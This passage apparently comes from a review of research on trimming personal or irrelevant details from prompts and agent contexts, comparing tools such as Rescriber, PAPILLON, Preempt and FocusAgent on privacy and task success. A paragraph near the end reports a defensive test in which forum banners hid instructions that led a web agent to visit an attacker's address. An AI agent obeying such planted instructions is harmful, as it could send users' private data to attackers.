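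Some predictions also hid more than the search result and still passed the usefulness test, especially on open-ended messages. This should not have happened if the search had found the true minimum. A model's answers vary between runs, so a version that fails once during the search may pass later, and the comparison model doesn't always rank versions as people would. The search result is therefore a good but inexact estimate of the least a prompt must disclose.

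Zhou and colleagues report that redacting every private detail often spoiled the answer, even though most details were individually unnecessary, so a system still has to predict which details can be removed together. The open-ended messages contained about 6.4 details each. If each detail independently had an 85.7% chance of being safe to redact, the rate suggested by the GPT-5 figure, redacting all of them would be safe for only about 37% of messages.

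### Why the experiment could not show an improvement

Neither usefulness test could show that trimming improved answers. The closed-ended test included only questions the model had answered correctly with the original prompt, so accuracy started at 100%. This excluded any question the model had got wrong because a private detail confused it, which is where trimming could have helped. On the open-ended questions, GPT-4o gave an answer the same pass whether it was better than the original or only equal to it.

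Harmlessness is also built into the method, because the search returns only versions that pass and falls back on the original message if none does. The experiment measured how much the search could remove under that condition, and errors by the judge could inflate the amount. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly passed 5% of inadequate answers. A search that had to get through 20 inadequate versions before reaching a good one would then have a 64% chance of stopping too early. The risk is higher for longer searches and lower for multiple-choice questions, which require five correct answers.

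A separate study with 90 participants is somewhat reassuring. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers out of 10, with the answer to the full message set at 10, and ran the search with different minimum scores. Participants then compared the resulting answers with the originals, and their judgments weren't limited to pass or fail.

| Minimum score | No difference | Preferred the original | Preferred the trimmed version |
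|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.8% | 32.6% | 30.5% |
| 9 | 30.9% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| 8 | 28.1% | 44.1% | 27.8% |

With the strictest minimum, people preferred answers to the trimmed and untrimmed prompts about equally often, as expected if trimming did no harm. Accepting even a slightly lower score produced answers that people liked noticeably less.

This is also the only part of the work that could have shown a benefit from trimming, and it did not. Although 30.5% of people preferred the trimmed version, slightly more preferred the original. Opinion would probably split similarly between two answers to the same full message, but the study did not test this.

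The lack of an average improvement is unsurprising for messages like these, because the users had chosen to include the details, which were short and rarely suggested a competing answer. An agent's context also contains material that nobody selected for the task, such as old mail and expired insurance numbers, and removing it could bring an improvement.

### The cost of searching

The search is more useful for measuring how much a prompt must disclose than for filtering prompts, because it needs the target model to answer the same request many times. With six private details, the first stage can require 12 trial answers, and the second has up to 729 versions to choose from. Each multiple-choice trial can take five runs. The search usually stops well before trying every version, but it would still be slow and expensive for an everyday message.

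The search would also fail to protect privacy if the target model ran on a remote server. It needs the answer to the full message to judge whether a trimmed answer is good enough, so the provider would receive every private detail before the trimming began. In the experiment, GPT-4o also read the full messages to find the private details. This does no further harm with public datasets, but a user with a new message would gain no privacy.

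The search can provide worked examples for training. Zhou and colleagues suggest using its results to train a small model that runs on the user's device and decides what to disclose in one pass, and *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* proposes a local trimmer trained in a broadly similar way. Such a model would require the search only during training. It would then have to recognize which details in unfamiliar messages the answer doesn't need, a task GPT-5 did badly without training.

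## Trimming by the user or by a local model

To protect a new message, the user or a program on the user's side has to choose what to remove before the remote model reads it. The user knows what the request is for and which details feel private, but checking every message takes effort. A small model on the user's device can do this instead, but it may misunderstand the request. Several research groups have built tools that divide the work differently. Some kept a strong model's answers about as good as they were with the untouched prompt, but none clearly improved them.

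### Highlighted details that the user can replace

*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension for ChatGPT that lets the user decide what to trim. When the user stops typing, the extension highlights names, places, dates, health details and other personal information in the draft. The user can replace each item with a placeholder, make it more general or keep it. If ChatGPT's reply contains placeholders, the extension replaces them with the original details.

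A language model finds the details to highlight. One version of Rescriber used Llama 3 8B, which runs on an ordinary recent laptop. The other used GPT-4o as a benchmark for accuracy, so OpenAI received the whole draft before the user removed anything. On 240 test texts, 94% of the items each model flagged were correct, but GPT-4o found 88% of the private details and Llama found only 63%.

Twelve ChatGPT users with privacy concerns tried both versions. Each used a prompt of their own and one from the researchers, which asked for a reply to an email, an analysis of a dataset, or a thank-you letter to a therapist. They most often removed names, locations and times, and they used placeholders more often than vaguer phrases. In the attempts that gave a satisfactory reply, they changed an average of 30 details in the dataset, about three or four in the email and the letter, and 1.3 in their own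 prompts. The average for their own prompts may be low because many did not want to share their more personal prompts in a recorded session.

Participants were satisfied with ChatGPT's reply in 49 of 58 attempts. For those 49, GPT-4o compared replies to the trimmed and original prompts on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal and lower scores meant the reply to the original was better. Content was slightly worse after trimming for the email, the letter and participants' own prompts (2.7 to 2.9), and more noticeably worse for the dataset (2.4), where placeholders had replaced much of the table. The average loss was probably larger, because the comparison left out the nine attempts that had not satisfied participants.

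Participants could not always tell which details ChatGPT needed. One removed health information and expected a less thorough reply, but found the new reply about as good as the original. Participants also had trouble noticing what the tool had missed. They removed about half as many details with the Llama version as with the GPT-4o version (4.1 per attempt against 8.0), yet rated the two about equally. A study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference in ratings, but the result suggests that an incomplete detector can feel as safe as a better one. One participant who noticed a missed detail said he lost all confidence in the tool.

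### Clues that people overlook

Removing names and dates does not stop a model from inferring private facts from the rest of the text. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can anticipate such inferences. (PII is personally identifiable information, such as a name or phone number.) The study showed 240 people in the United States short synthetic comments, from each of which a language model could infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute.

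On average, participants recognized the inferable attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). On a second score, which also gave credit for ruling out the other seven attributes, they averaged 0.58, only slightly above the 0.50 they would have scored by answering "likely" to everything or "unlikely" to everything.

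The researchers then told participants which attribute a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent that inference. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded with 50%. Among the comments in which Rescriber flagged something, replacing the flagged text with placeholders worked for 24%, and replacing it with vaguer phrases worked for 12%. Rescriber's designers had not built it to catch indirect clues, however.

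In one comment, a ghost story about the Residenz palace revealed that the writer lived in Munich. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred the city. A participant wrote about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man instead, which prevented the inference. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common method and blocked the inference 37% of the time, compared with 63% to 71% for deleting the clue, generalizing it or making it ambiguous. The researchers chose the sample to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are too high for rewrites in general, but the difference between methods is still informative.

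The study compared the meaning of the original and rewritten comments but didn't compare the quality of answers to them. ChatGPT's higher success rate wouldn't help a user who wants to keep the original from OpenAI, because ChatGPT has to read the comment to rewrite it.

### Rewriting a prompt around its purpose

A model on the user's device avoids that problem. In *Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), a local model identifies the topic and the task, sorts the sensitive details by whether they are essential to the user's purpose, and suggests a rewrite without the non-essential ones. The user can accept the suggestion, edit it or go back to the original.

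In the paper's main example, Jane writes that she is a single parent of two, has just received a diabetes diagnosis and wants affordable treatment options. The tool keeps the diagnosis and removes her name, her family situation and the word "affordable". It suggests a prompt requesting advice on managing a health condition and finding treatment options for diabetes. Removing "affordable" hides her financial worries but also drops part of her question, so the remote model might recommend treatments she can't pay for. Jane could put the word back when she reviews the rewrite, if she notices it is missing.

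To build a test set, Ngong and colleagues started with more than 90,000 ShareGPT conversations and kept 11,305 that consisted of a single message of reasonable length and its reply. A large judge model, Llama 3.1 405B, then picked out 2,849 in which it could clearly separate essential details from unnecessary ones. Three smaller models rewrote these prompts, and the judge listed the sensitive details in each rewrite. The main measures were

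privacy gain = 1 − similarity(*N*, *N*′)

utility = (essential details with a close match in the rewrite) / (essential details in the original)

where *N* and *N*′ are the non-essential details in the original and the rewrite. If either list is empty, the privacy gain is 1. A close match is one whose similarity in meaning, on an automatic scale, exceeds 0.5.

Privacy gain ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 and utility from 0.51 to 0.61, so 39% to 49% of the essential details had no close match in the rewrite. Ngong and colleagues attribute much of this to the measure, which can miss a detail that the rewrite splits in two or merges with another. When the judge model assessed 100 prompts per model directly, with yes-or-no questions, utility rose to 0.83–0.86 and the privacy scores stayed similar.

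Individual scores can be misleading. One user asked for a rhyming Valentine's Day poem for his wife, Gili. The rewrite asked for a poem for Gili but left out the request for rhyme, Valentine's Day and the marriage. Its utility was 0.5, and it received a perfect privacy gain even though it kept her name, presumably because the judge considered the name essential.

Ngong and colleagues also asked 24 people to review 20 original prompts and their rewrites. They report that 76% preferred the rewrites and 86% thought the rewrites kept the essential information, though the exact percentages fit 21 respondents, not 24. The reviewers compared prompts, not answers, so their preference does not show whether the answers stayed as good.

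### A local model that writes its own question

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) lets a local model use a remote model's help without forwarding the user's message. The local model first writes a new prompt that leaves out the private details. The remote model answers that prompt, and the local model combines the answer with the original message to write the final reply. For example, if a user wants to paraphrase a text message about a named customer's clothes, the remote model receives a request to paraphrase a message about "a customer's attire".

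Li and colleagues tested this on 237 real chatbot messages, mostly about job applications, finances and emails. Quality was the share of replies that a judge model rated at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 reply. Leakage was the share of private details that reached the remote model. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini as the remote model and Llama 3.1 8B as the local one.

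| Arrangement | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model, untouched message | 88.2% | 100% |
| Remote model, private details redacted | 77.2% | 0% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | 0% |

Plain redaction lowered quality by 11 points, while PAPILLON lowered it by less than three, or about six messages out of 237. That small drop could be due to chance, as could PAPILLON's four-point advantage over the local model alone. The judge also counted a reply as good enough if its verdict changed when the two replies swapped places, which somewhat inflates all the quality scores.

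When GPT-3.5-turbo was the remote model, quality rose from 64.3% with the untouched prompt to 83.8%. The local Llama model scored 81.5% on its own, so most of the improvement probably came from having a better model write the final reply. The increase does not show that removing private details helped GPT-3.5-turbo.

The rewritten prompts sometimes omitted critical information or made a completely different request. One user wanted an email rewritten, but the local model sent the remote model a question about cost-effective transport. The method is also poorly suited to tasks that depend on the exact text. In *Prϵϵmpt*, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2026) found that PAPILLON's translations were mostly worse than translations of the unmodified sentences. However, they were comparing PAPILLON with their own system, and they acknowledge that a better setup might have improved PAPILLON's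 results.

### Replacing values instead of deleting them

Preempt, a system that runs on the user's device, changes private values in a prompt but leaves the rest as it is. It uses format-preserving encryption for names, card numbers and other details whose exact value should not affect the answer. This turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number and a name into another name, and a secret key lets the software reverse the change in the reply. Preempt adds random noise to ages, salaries and other numbers that the model may need to reason about.

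In Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' worked example, the user writes that Adam earns $80,000 and Bob earns $60,000, and asks who earns more. The remote model receives the prompt with Jane earning $82,744 and Will earning $58,634, and answers that Jane earns more. Preempt then decrypts "Jane" to "Adam", so the user sees the correct answer. If a trimmer had deleted the salaries, no model could have answered the question. Deleting only the names would have left it answerable but revealed both exact salaries.

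The method works here because the noise is small compared with the gap between the salaries. If Bob earned $79,000 and the two amounts of noise were swapped, the model would receive $78,634 for Adam and $81,744 for Bob, and give the wrong answer. Noise also distorts exact calculations. If the user had asked how much more Adam earns, the answer would have been $24,110 instead of $20,000. Preempt can't correct this afterwards because it keeps no record of the original numbers.

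The user controls the amount of noise with a setting called ε. The probability that Preempt replaces a number *x* with *i* is proportional to

exp(−ε|*x* − *i*| / 2)

so values near the true one are the most likely. If salaries move in steps of $1,000 and ε is 1, a result $2,000 away from the truth is about 37% as likely as the true value, and a result $10,000 away is less than 1% as likely. A smaller ε spreads the results more widely. This makes it hard to distinguish salaries that are close together, but the provider still learns roughly what each person earns. Preempt also divides ε among the numbers in a prompt, so each number becomes noisier when there are many of them.

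If Preempt added noise separately to a monthly salary of $1,000 and an annual salary of $12,000, the two figures would become inconsistent. The user can supply a rule that links them, and Preempt then adds noise to the monthly figure and multiplies the result by twelve to get the annual one.

#### Which tasks kept their quality

Quality stayed about the same on tasks that did not depend on exact values. In tests by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered every question that involved comparing credit card balances or looking up facts about an order. GPT-4o's German translations of altered sentences with names scored 0.278, compared with 0.287 for the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with a human translation. Gemini 1.5's score rose from 0.334 to 0.341. These small differences are probably noise, since the main test had about 50 sentences per language.

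On calculations from financial reports, GPT-4o's median error rose from zero with the original numbers to about 4% with ε at 1 and 40% with ε at 0.1. But the largest errors shrank with ε at 1. A quarter of the answers to the original reports were off by at least 12.7 times the correct value, compared with about one times the correct value with ε at 1. The researchers suggest that noise prevents some extreme answers. None of the other experiments came as close to showing that protecting the data improves performance, but an answer that is off by the whole correct value is still useless.

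The form of the replacement also affects accuracy, even when the same information is hidden. GPT-4 correctly answered all 31 questions that required looking up facts when the substitutes kept the original format. Its accuracy fell to 77% with substitutes in the wrong format, such as an eight-digit postcode, and to 71% with random strings.

Preempt protects only the values its detector recognizes. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that it identified 97% of the private values in the translation tests, compared with 71% for PAPILLON. It is not designed to hide what the surrounding text reveals. If Adam writes that he has diabetes, the provider may not learn his name but still reads about the illness, and any clues to his identity remain in the text.

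### Judging what a stronger model needs

The tools differ most in how much they ask of the user.

| Tool | Who carries the effort | Who receives the original | Quality against the untouched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescriber | The user decides on each flagged detail | Only the user's device with Llama; OpenAI as well with GPT-4o | Fell slightly; fell more for the dataset |
| Ngong and colleagues' tool | A local model rewrites; the user reviews | Only the user's device | Unclear; people compared prompts, not answers |
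| PAPILLON | A local model does all the extra work | Only the user's device, though some details leak | Fell slightly with GPT-4o-mini |
| Preempt | Local software, after the user sets ε | Only the user's device, apart from missed values | Held for translation and lookups; fell for calculations |

Having a local model trim the context saves the user time, but that model has to judge what a stronger model could do with each detail. It can remove information that the stronger model needs and can't recover, or leave in private details that the task doesn't require. This is hard for larger models too. Even GPT-5 was poor at predicting the minimum information it would need itself.

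Recognizing that a detail matters can be easier than knowing how to use it. A small model might keep a drug allergy in a question about antibiotics even if it doesn't know which antibiotic is safe. But sometimes relevance depends on knowledge that only the stronger model has. In a question about a fever, a recent holiday may look like an irrelevant private detail to a trimmer that doesn't know which infections are common at the destination.

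PAPILLON's results suggest that this problem is worst for the users who most need a remote model. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama as the local model, quality was only 58% and 39% of the private details leaked. The 8-billion-parameter Llama leaked far less, but it could already answer most of the messages acceptably alone. Size was not the only factor. The 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small matched the 8-billion-parameter Llama's quality but leaked 27% of the private details, partly because it protected people's names more carefully than nationalities and company names.

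Preempt relies less on judging relevance. Its detector has to recognize a salary but not determine whether the question depends on it, because an approximate salary stays in the prompt either way. When relevance is uncertain, this is less likely to harm the answer than deletion. However, irrelevant facts also stay in the prompt in some form, including many that Ngong and colleagues' tool would remove.

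Users and local models also tend to have different information, so a tool could remove clearly irrelevant details automatically and ask the user only about doubtful ones. Jane may not know what a remote model needs to compare diabetes treatments, but she knows she asked about the price. One question about the word "affordable" would be a small interruption in a chat. But a web agent may read a new page at every step, so its local filter has to make most of these choices without asking.

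## Agent trials that trim for accuracy and cost

Trials of whole agents can show whether a shorter context helps an agent finish a multi-step task, which experiments with single questions cannot. Researchers ran the trials in this section to save money and prevent errors, so they counted completed tasks and tokens but not the personal details that reached each recipient. Some agents completed many more tasks after trimming, but others did worse, usually because the trimmer had removed something the agent needed for its next action.

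### An expense agent that drops old tool results

Microsoft researchers reported the largest gain. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5 agent that enters hotel bills into the company's business software, Dynamics 365. The agent has to split each bill into lines such as room, tax and breakfast, give each line one of 23 categories, and continue until the amount left to assign is exactly zero. Any remainder counts as a failure because the software won't finalize the report. The researchers ran each version of the agent five times on 50 bills with 4 to 23 lines each.

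Each tool call returns a snapshot of the whole form, 500 to 3,000 tokens long. A complex bill takes 15 to 30 calls, so the full history can exceed 150,000 tokens. Most of those snapshots are out of date, because every new line changes the form.

Before each call to the model, a program deletes all but the latest *N* tool results from the history, along with the agent's message that requested each deleted result. The user's request and the rest of the conversation stay. In some versions, a model then summarizes the most recently deleted material, up to a limit *W*, and the program inserts the summary where the deleted material began. Entering one line takes two or three calls, so with *N* = 5 the agent sees about two lines' worth of work.

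| What the agent saw of its past tool results | Bills completed | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 71.0% | 1,481 |
| Last 3 | 74.0% | 425 |
| Last 5 | 79.0% | 535 |
| Last 10 | 80.0% | 820 |
| Last 5, with a summary (*W* = 1) | 86.4% | 540 |
| Last 5, with a summary (*W* = 3) | 91.6% | 553 |
| Last 5, with a summary (*W* = 5) | 92.0% | 575 |
| Last 5, with a summary of everything deleted | 92.0% | 615 |

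With the last five results and a summary at *W* = 3, the agent used 63% fewer tokens than with its full history, and the test took 5.8 hours instead of 14.6. The token counts are probably averages per bill, although Lodha and colleagues describe them as totals for all 50 bills. If they were totals, the agent's output of about 2,500 tokens would come to 50 per bill, too few for 15 or more tool calls. The percentage saved is the same either way.

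The benefit of deletion alone is less certain than the benefit of deletion with a summary. The standard deviation of success rates between runs was 4.4 points with the full history and 8.2 with the last five results, so chance could explain part of the eight-point gain. The five-point loss from keeping three results instead of five is uncertain for the same reason. With the summary, the gain over the full history was about 21 points and the standard deviation was only 1.7, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gain.

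#### Outdated balances and missing ones

The researchers attributed 34 of the 73 failures with the full history to acting on an outdated snapshot. In one, the agent went back to an early snapshot and entered a $180 room charge that was already on the form. An old snapshot is competing content, like the expired insurance number in the dental booking. Keeping only the last five results reduced these failures to six.

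But failures from stopping too early rose from 9 to 18. In one example, the form showed $240 left to assign and the agent added a $45 parking charge. The snapshot with the balance then dropped out of the history, and the agent submitted the form with $195 still unassigned. Adding the summary cut these failures to 3.

One example summary records that the agent opened a report, clicked "Itemize", and added a room line of $180.00 and a tax line of $14.40. It did not need to state the balance. The agent also did much better with five results and a short summary than with ten full results, so remembering more steps cannot be the whole explanation. A list of completed actions shows progress without adding another outdated form. The program deletes only tool calls and their results, so if it trims the same history repeatedly, earlier summaries would build up into a log of the task.

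This task suits trimming because the agent can recover almost everything it forgets. The user's request lists every item and amount on the bill, and the form shows what the agent has already entered. If an agent instead needed a confirmation code it had read ten pages earlier, it couldn't recover the code from either source.

Using the summary instead of the full history also raised completion for other kinds of expenses, from 76.0% to 95.0% for flights and car rentals and from 75.6% to 96.1% for meals and gifts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained less on the hotel bills, from 88.0% to 94.5%, partly because it had less room to improve. Its trimmed runs used 37% fewer tokens but took 11.3 hours instead of 6.2.

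### Filters that shorten web pages

Unlike the expense agent's trimmer, which could select by age alone, a web agent's trimmer has to decide which parts of the current page matter before the agent has chosen its next action. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to a second, usually smaller model. This model receives the user's goal and the page's accessibility tree, a structured text description of its elements, with every line numbered. It lists the lines that seem relevant, and software deletes the others and notes how many it removed. The main model then chooses an action based on what remains.

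The researchers tested this on WorkArena L1, a set of 330 office tasks such as filling in forms and sorting lists, mainly using GPT-4.1. For comparison, they tried filters that cut the page into pieces and kept the ten that best matched the goal and the agent's earlier actions. Some filters matched keywords, and others compared embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning.

| Filter | Share of the page removed | Tasks completed |
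|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.6% |
| FocusAgent with GPT-5-mini | 61% | 53.2% |
| FocusAgent with GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 51.5% |
| FocusAgent with Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 48.8% |
| FocusAgent with Qwen3-8B | 60% | 43.9% |
| Keywords, 400-token pieces | 32% | 53.3% |
| Keywords, 200-token pieces | 56% | 45.8% |
| OpenAI embeddings, 400-token pieces | 31% | 46.4% |
| OpenAI embeddings, 200-token pieces | 54% | 42.4% |

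No filter had a higher success rate than the full page. FocusAgent with GPT-5-mini came close and cut the cost of the whole test from $55.60 to $38.10, including the filter. But each success rate has a margin of error of more than five points, so the small difference doesn't establish that the trimming was harmless.

#### Why matching words is not enough

A keyword filter scores each piece of the page by the words it shares with the goal and the earlier actions, with rare words counting more. A piece that shares no words scores zero. If the user asks for a dental check-up next week, the filter will find the heading "Book a check-up". It may drop a button labelled "Continue" or a warning that a required field is empty, although the agent can't finish the booking without them. Comparing embeddings can match different wordings of the same idea, but "Continue" isn't close in meaning to a dental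 check-up either.

Kerboua and colleagues suggest that this is why the filters lost accuracy. To act, an agent needs the page's current state and the result of its last click, and the goal rarely mentions either. Larger pieces helped, presumably because a needed button was more likely to be in the same piece as text that matched the goal, but the filter then removed much less.

*Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that took successful runs, deleted elements from the page's HTML, and searched for the smallest deletion that made the agent fail. On WorkArena, that deletion averaged 1.9 elements, and in 80% of cases it was a single one. Such an element is necessary but not sufficient, so the agent would probably also fail if it saw nothing else. A filter can therefore remove nearly all the irrelevant text and still make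 the agent fail by also removing one button it needs.

In one case, filters that matched page text against the goal dropped a control the agent needed, because the control's text shared no words with the goal. A program with rules about page structure kept the control. The researchers had optimized this program on examples of necessary elements from the same benchmark. The program made each step 2.2 times faster, but the agent kept only 84% of its original success rate. Filtering with a large model retained more of the necessary elements but took too long. The researchers' adaptation of FocusAgent, in which a 397-billion-parameter model read the HTML, took 106 seconds per page, compared with 66 seconds for a whole step without a filter.

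### Compact pages for weaker models

The effect of shortening a page also depends on the model that reads it. When Kerboua and colleagues used Qwen3-235B as the main model, FocusAgent raised its success on WorkArena from 27.0% to 38.2%. GPT-5-mini did the filtering, so part of the gain could come from a good model's judgment of what mattered, as with PAPILLON's local model. But filtering with the small Qwen3.5-9B also raised success, to 34.2%. Filtering made little difference on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on sites such as a shop and a forum, where Qwen3-235B completed about 22% of tasks with or without FocusAgent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with filtering on both benchmarks, mostly because the filter returned too little of the page.

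*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider comparison, in which models received either a page's accessibility tree, about 6,700 tokens per step, or its HTML, about 57,000. The table shows the percentage of WorkArena tasks that some of these models completed, with reasoning set to high where it was adjustable.

| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8 | 73.3 |
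| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5 | 56.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.4 | 27.6 |
| o3-mini | 39.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2 | 3.6 |

Stronger models did better with the full HTML page, and most weaker ones did better with the compact version. More reasoning also made the full page more useful. GPT-5.1 gained 8.8 points from HTML with little reasoning and 17.5 with a lot.

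The stronger models benefited from the content of the longer page rather than its length. The HTML included layout information that the accessibility tree left out, such as which element lies on top of another. With HTML, agents less often tried to click on covered elements, though Enomoto and colleagues did not remove the layout information to confirm that it was the cause. GPT-5.1's gain came almost entirely from filtering lists, sorting lists and reading dashboards, while it did slightly worse at filling in forms. The compact page had therefore lost material that was relevant for the stronger models. The weaker models could not make good use of that material, and on the longer page gpt-oss-20b more often tried to act on elements that did not exist.

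In the same experiments, agents did better with some record of earlier pages. Adding the previous nine accessibility trees raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 55.8% to 58.8%. Adding only the changes between pages gave the same result with about a third of the tokens. Agents with a history tended to repeat their last action less often. This fits the expense study, in which the agent needed a record of its past actions but did not need to reread every old form.

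### Duplicate text and extra steps

Some trimming removes no information. Accessibility trees often contain the same words twice, once as the name of a button and again as the text inside it. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) deleted the second copy with a fixed rule and measured the effect on WebArena with Gemini 3 Flash.

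The effect on success was small and inconsistent. Averaged over 655 tasks, success rose from 41.4% to 42.6% when the agent could take 10 steps but fell from 45.4% to 44.8% when it could take 15. When the researchers applied the rule to agents with added memory or skill systems, success rose in three of six comparisons and fell in the other three. Token use fell in nearly every setting.

Raising the step limit from 10 to 15 had a clearer effect, adding four points without any trimming. Trimming did not reliably improve the agent's decisions, but it let the agent take more steps with about the same number of tokens. The agent with 15 steps and no duplicate text used about 74,000 tokens per task, almost the same as the untrimmed agent with 10 steps, and completed 44.8% of tasks instead of 41.4%.

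### Searches that end too early

Extra steps also explain much of the benefit in research tasks, where an agent may run dozens of web searches to answer one question. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how four open-weight models fail on such tasks. As the context grew, the models more often gave up or submitted a wrong answer marked as uncertain, long before they reached their context limits. This happened even on questions the same model answered correctly in most of its other attempts.

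These endings were more common when a larger share of the agent's steps had been failed attempts, even at the same context length. They were also generally more common in longer contexts, even at the same share of failed attempts. Harder questions may cause both the failed attempts and the giving up, so this doesn't prove that the record of failure makes the model give up. But telling the models to keep searching barely helped. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, it lowered Qwen3.5-397B's rate of such endings from 53.4% to 53.0%.

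Trimming the context helped much more. The table shows Qwen3.5-397B's results on BrowseComp. Runs without an answer had usually reached the 100-turn limit.

| Treatment of the context | Correct | Average tool calls | Gave up, or wrong and unsure | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0% |
| Keep tool results from the last three turns | 43.8% | 40.5 | 33.8% | 4.2% |
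| The same, with summaries | 48.2% | 46.8 | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Summarize at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% |
| Give parts of the task to sub-agents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% |

The gains came with up to nearly three times as many tool calls, and Xia and colleagues conclude that trimming works mainly by letting the agent search for longer. Trimming more aggressively, by summarizing the agent's history at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, cut the share of runs that ended in giving up or doubt from 20.2% to 2.4% but raised accuracy only from 45.0% to 46.6%. Most of the runs that no longer gave up ran out of turns instead.

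A fair test of trimming therefore has to give the untrimmed agent as many tool calls as the trimmed one. The researchers did this by running the untrimmed agent several times, discarding answers it was unsure of, and taking a majority vote. On xbench-DeepSearch, where the models gave up less often, this approach matched or beat the best trimming method. On BrowseComp and a related benchmark, trimming still did better, so extra tool calls don't fully explain its benefit there.

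The best method also depended on the model. Using sub-agents gave Qwen3.5-397B its highest average accuracy over the three benchmarks, but was the least accurate of the seven trimming methods for GLM-4.7. Deleting old results made the search agents less likely to stop too soon, because it removed the record of their failed attempts. The same method made the expense agent more likely to stop too soon, because it removed the balance the agent needed to know it should continue.

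### Removing instructions and tools

*SHARP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents need all the instructions and tools that developers add over time. The researchers disabled these components one at a time to estimate how much each contributed to success and cost, then removed the least useful ones in groups.

In one shopping task, an agent had to choose five items of clothing and footwear at the lowest total price. Its instructions included a module on looking for cheaper alternatives. It found the right five items, then made 26 more searches and opened 26 more product pages without changing its selection. Without the module, it chose the same items at the same price and used 74% fewer tokens.

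Removing a tool from PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers, had the opposite effect. The tool let the agent submit its answer and stop. Without it, the agent in one run produced an answer but couldn't end the task, so it kept searching papers and answering again until it ran out of steps. Those extra steps added far more to the run's cost than removing the tool's text from each prompt saved.

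The same contrast appeared in OpenHands, a general-purpose agent tested on a set of research questions. Its success rate rose from 29.4% to 35.0% when the researchers removed 24 of its 27 components, then fell to 14.4% when they removed the last three. The 35.0% was the best score among about ten versions tested on the same questions, so luck may account for some of the gain. PaperQA2, however, did best with all its components.

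### What other parties still receive

None of these trials measured exposure, so their performance gains are not evidence of a privacy gain. The expense study also used synthetic and anonymized data. Some of the trimming could not have reduced exposure. Deleting a second copy of a button's label leaves the first in place, and an instruction to look for cheaper shoes reveals nothing about the user.

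The expense agent's trimming reduced how often the model provider received the same facts but hid none of them, because the provider had received each form snapshot several steps before the program deleted it. The summaries also repeated details such as the report number and the amounts, and the bill was part of the user's request, which the program never trimmed. From a real hotel bill, the provider would still learn where the employee stayed, when, and what she ordered from room service.

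FocusAgent's filtering model reads the whole page, so when OpenAI supplied both the filter and the main model, as with GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1, it still received everything. If different companies supply the two models, the main model's provider receives less, but the filter's provider still receives the whole page.

A filter on the user's own device would avoid this, but the two models in the test small enough for a powerful personal computer, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-8B, lost about 5 and 10 points compared with the full page. Keyword matching needs very little computing power, and with 400-token pieces it removed a third of the page for almost no measured loss. Nobody checked whether that third contained anything private. Because keyword matching looks for words from the goal, it would also tend to keep a line with the user's name if the goal includes that name.

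In *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Gaur and Lane (2026) propose that agents stop rereading the page at every step. A separate model call would read the full page and extract the relevant elements, and it would run again only when the page changed or an action failed. This is a position paper and reports no trial results. The design would reduce the number of full readings, but the separate call would still read the whole page, as FocusAgent's filter does.

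Trimming can increase exposure if it makes the agent more active. After trimming, the search agents made up to nearly three times as many tool calls, and each call sends a query to a search engine or a request to a website. The benchmark questions were public, so the extra calls did no harm in the trial. But if a user asked an agent to research her symptoms, more searches could reveal more about her to more companies.

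Filtering may still protect users from pages that contain hidden instructions for the agent. On 114 forum tasks, Kerboua and colleagues added banners with hidden instructions to visit another address. GPT-4.1 followed them in 32.1% of tasks with only a warning about such attacks, and in 0.9% with both the warning and the filter. It also completed slightly more of its real tasks with the filter, 42.1% compared with 39.2%. An attacker could use the same method to make an agent send out private data, though the researchers tested only whether it went to the address. The filter was far less useful against pop-ups. It removed the malicious text, but the button that closed the pop-up contained the same text, so the filter removed the button too and the agent completed only 2% of its tasks.

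## Agent trials that trim for privacy

Several research groups have measured how much private information agents collect or pass on, and have tried to reduce it by discouraging agents from opening unneeded records, filtering pages before a remote model reads them, or rewriting messages before another company receives them. Most of these methods reduced exposure considerably, but none clearly raised the share of tasks that agents completed. Only some of the trials ran whole tasks both with and without the method.

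### Records that agents open unnecessarily

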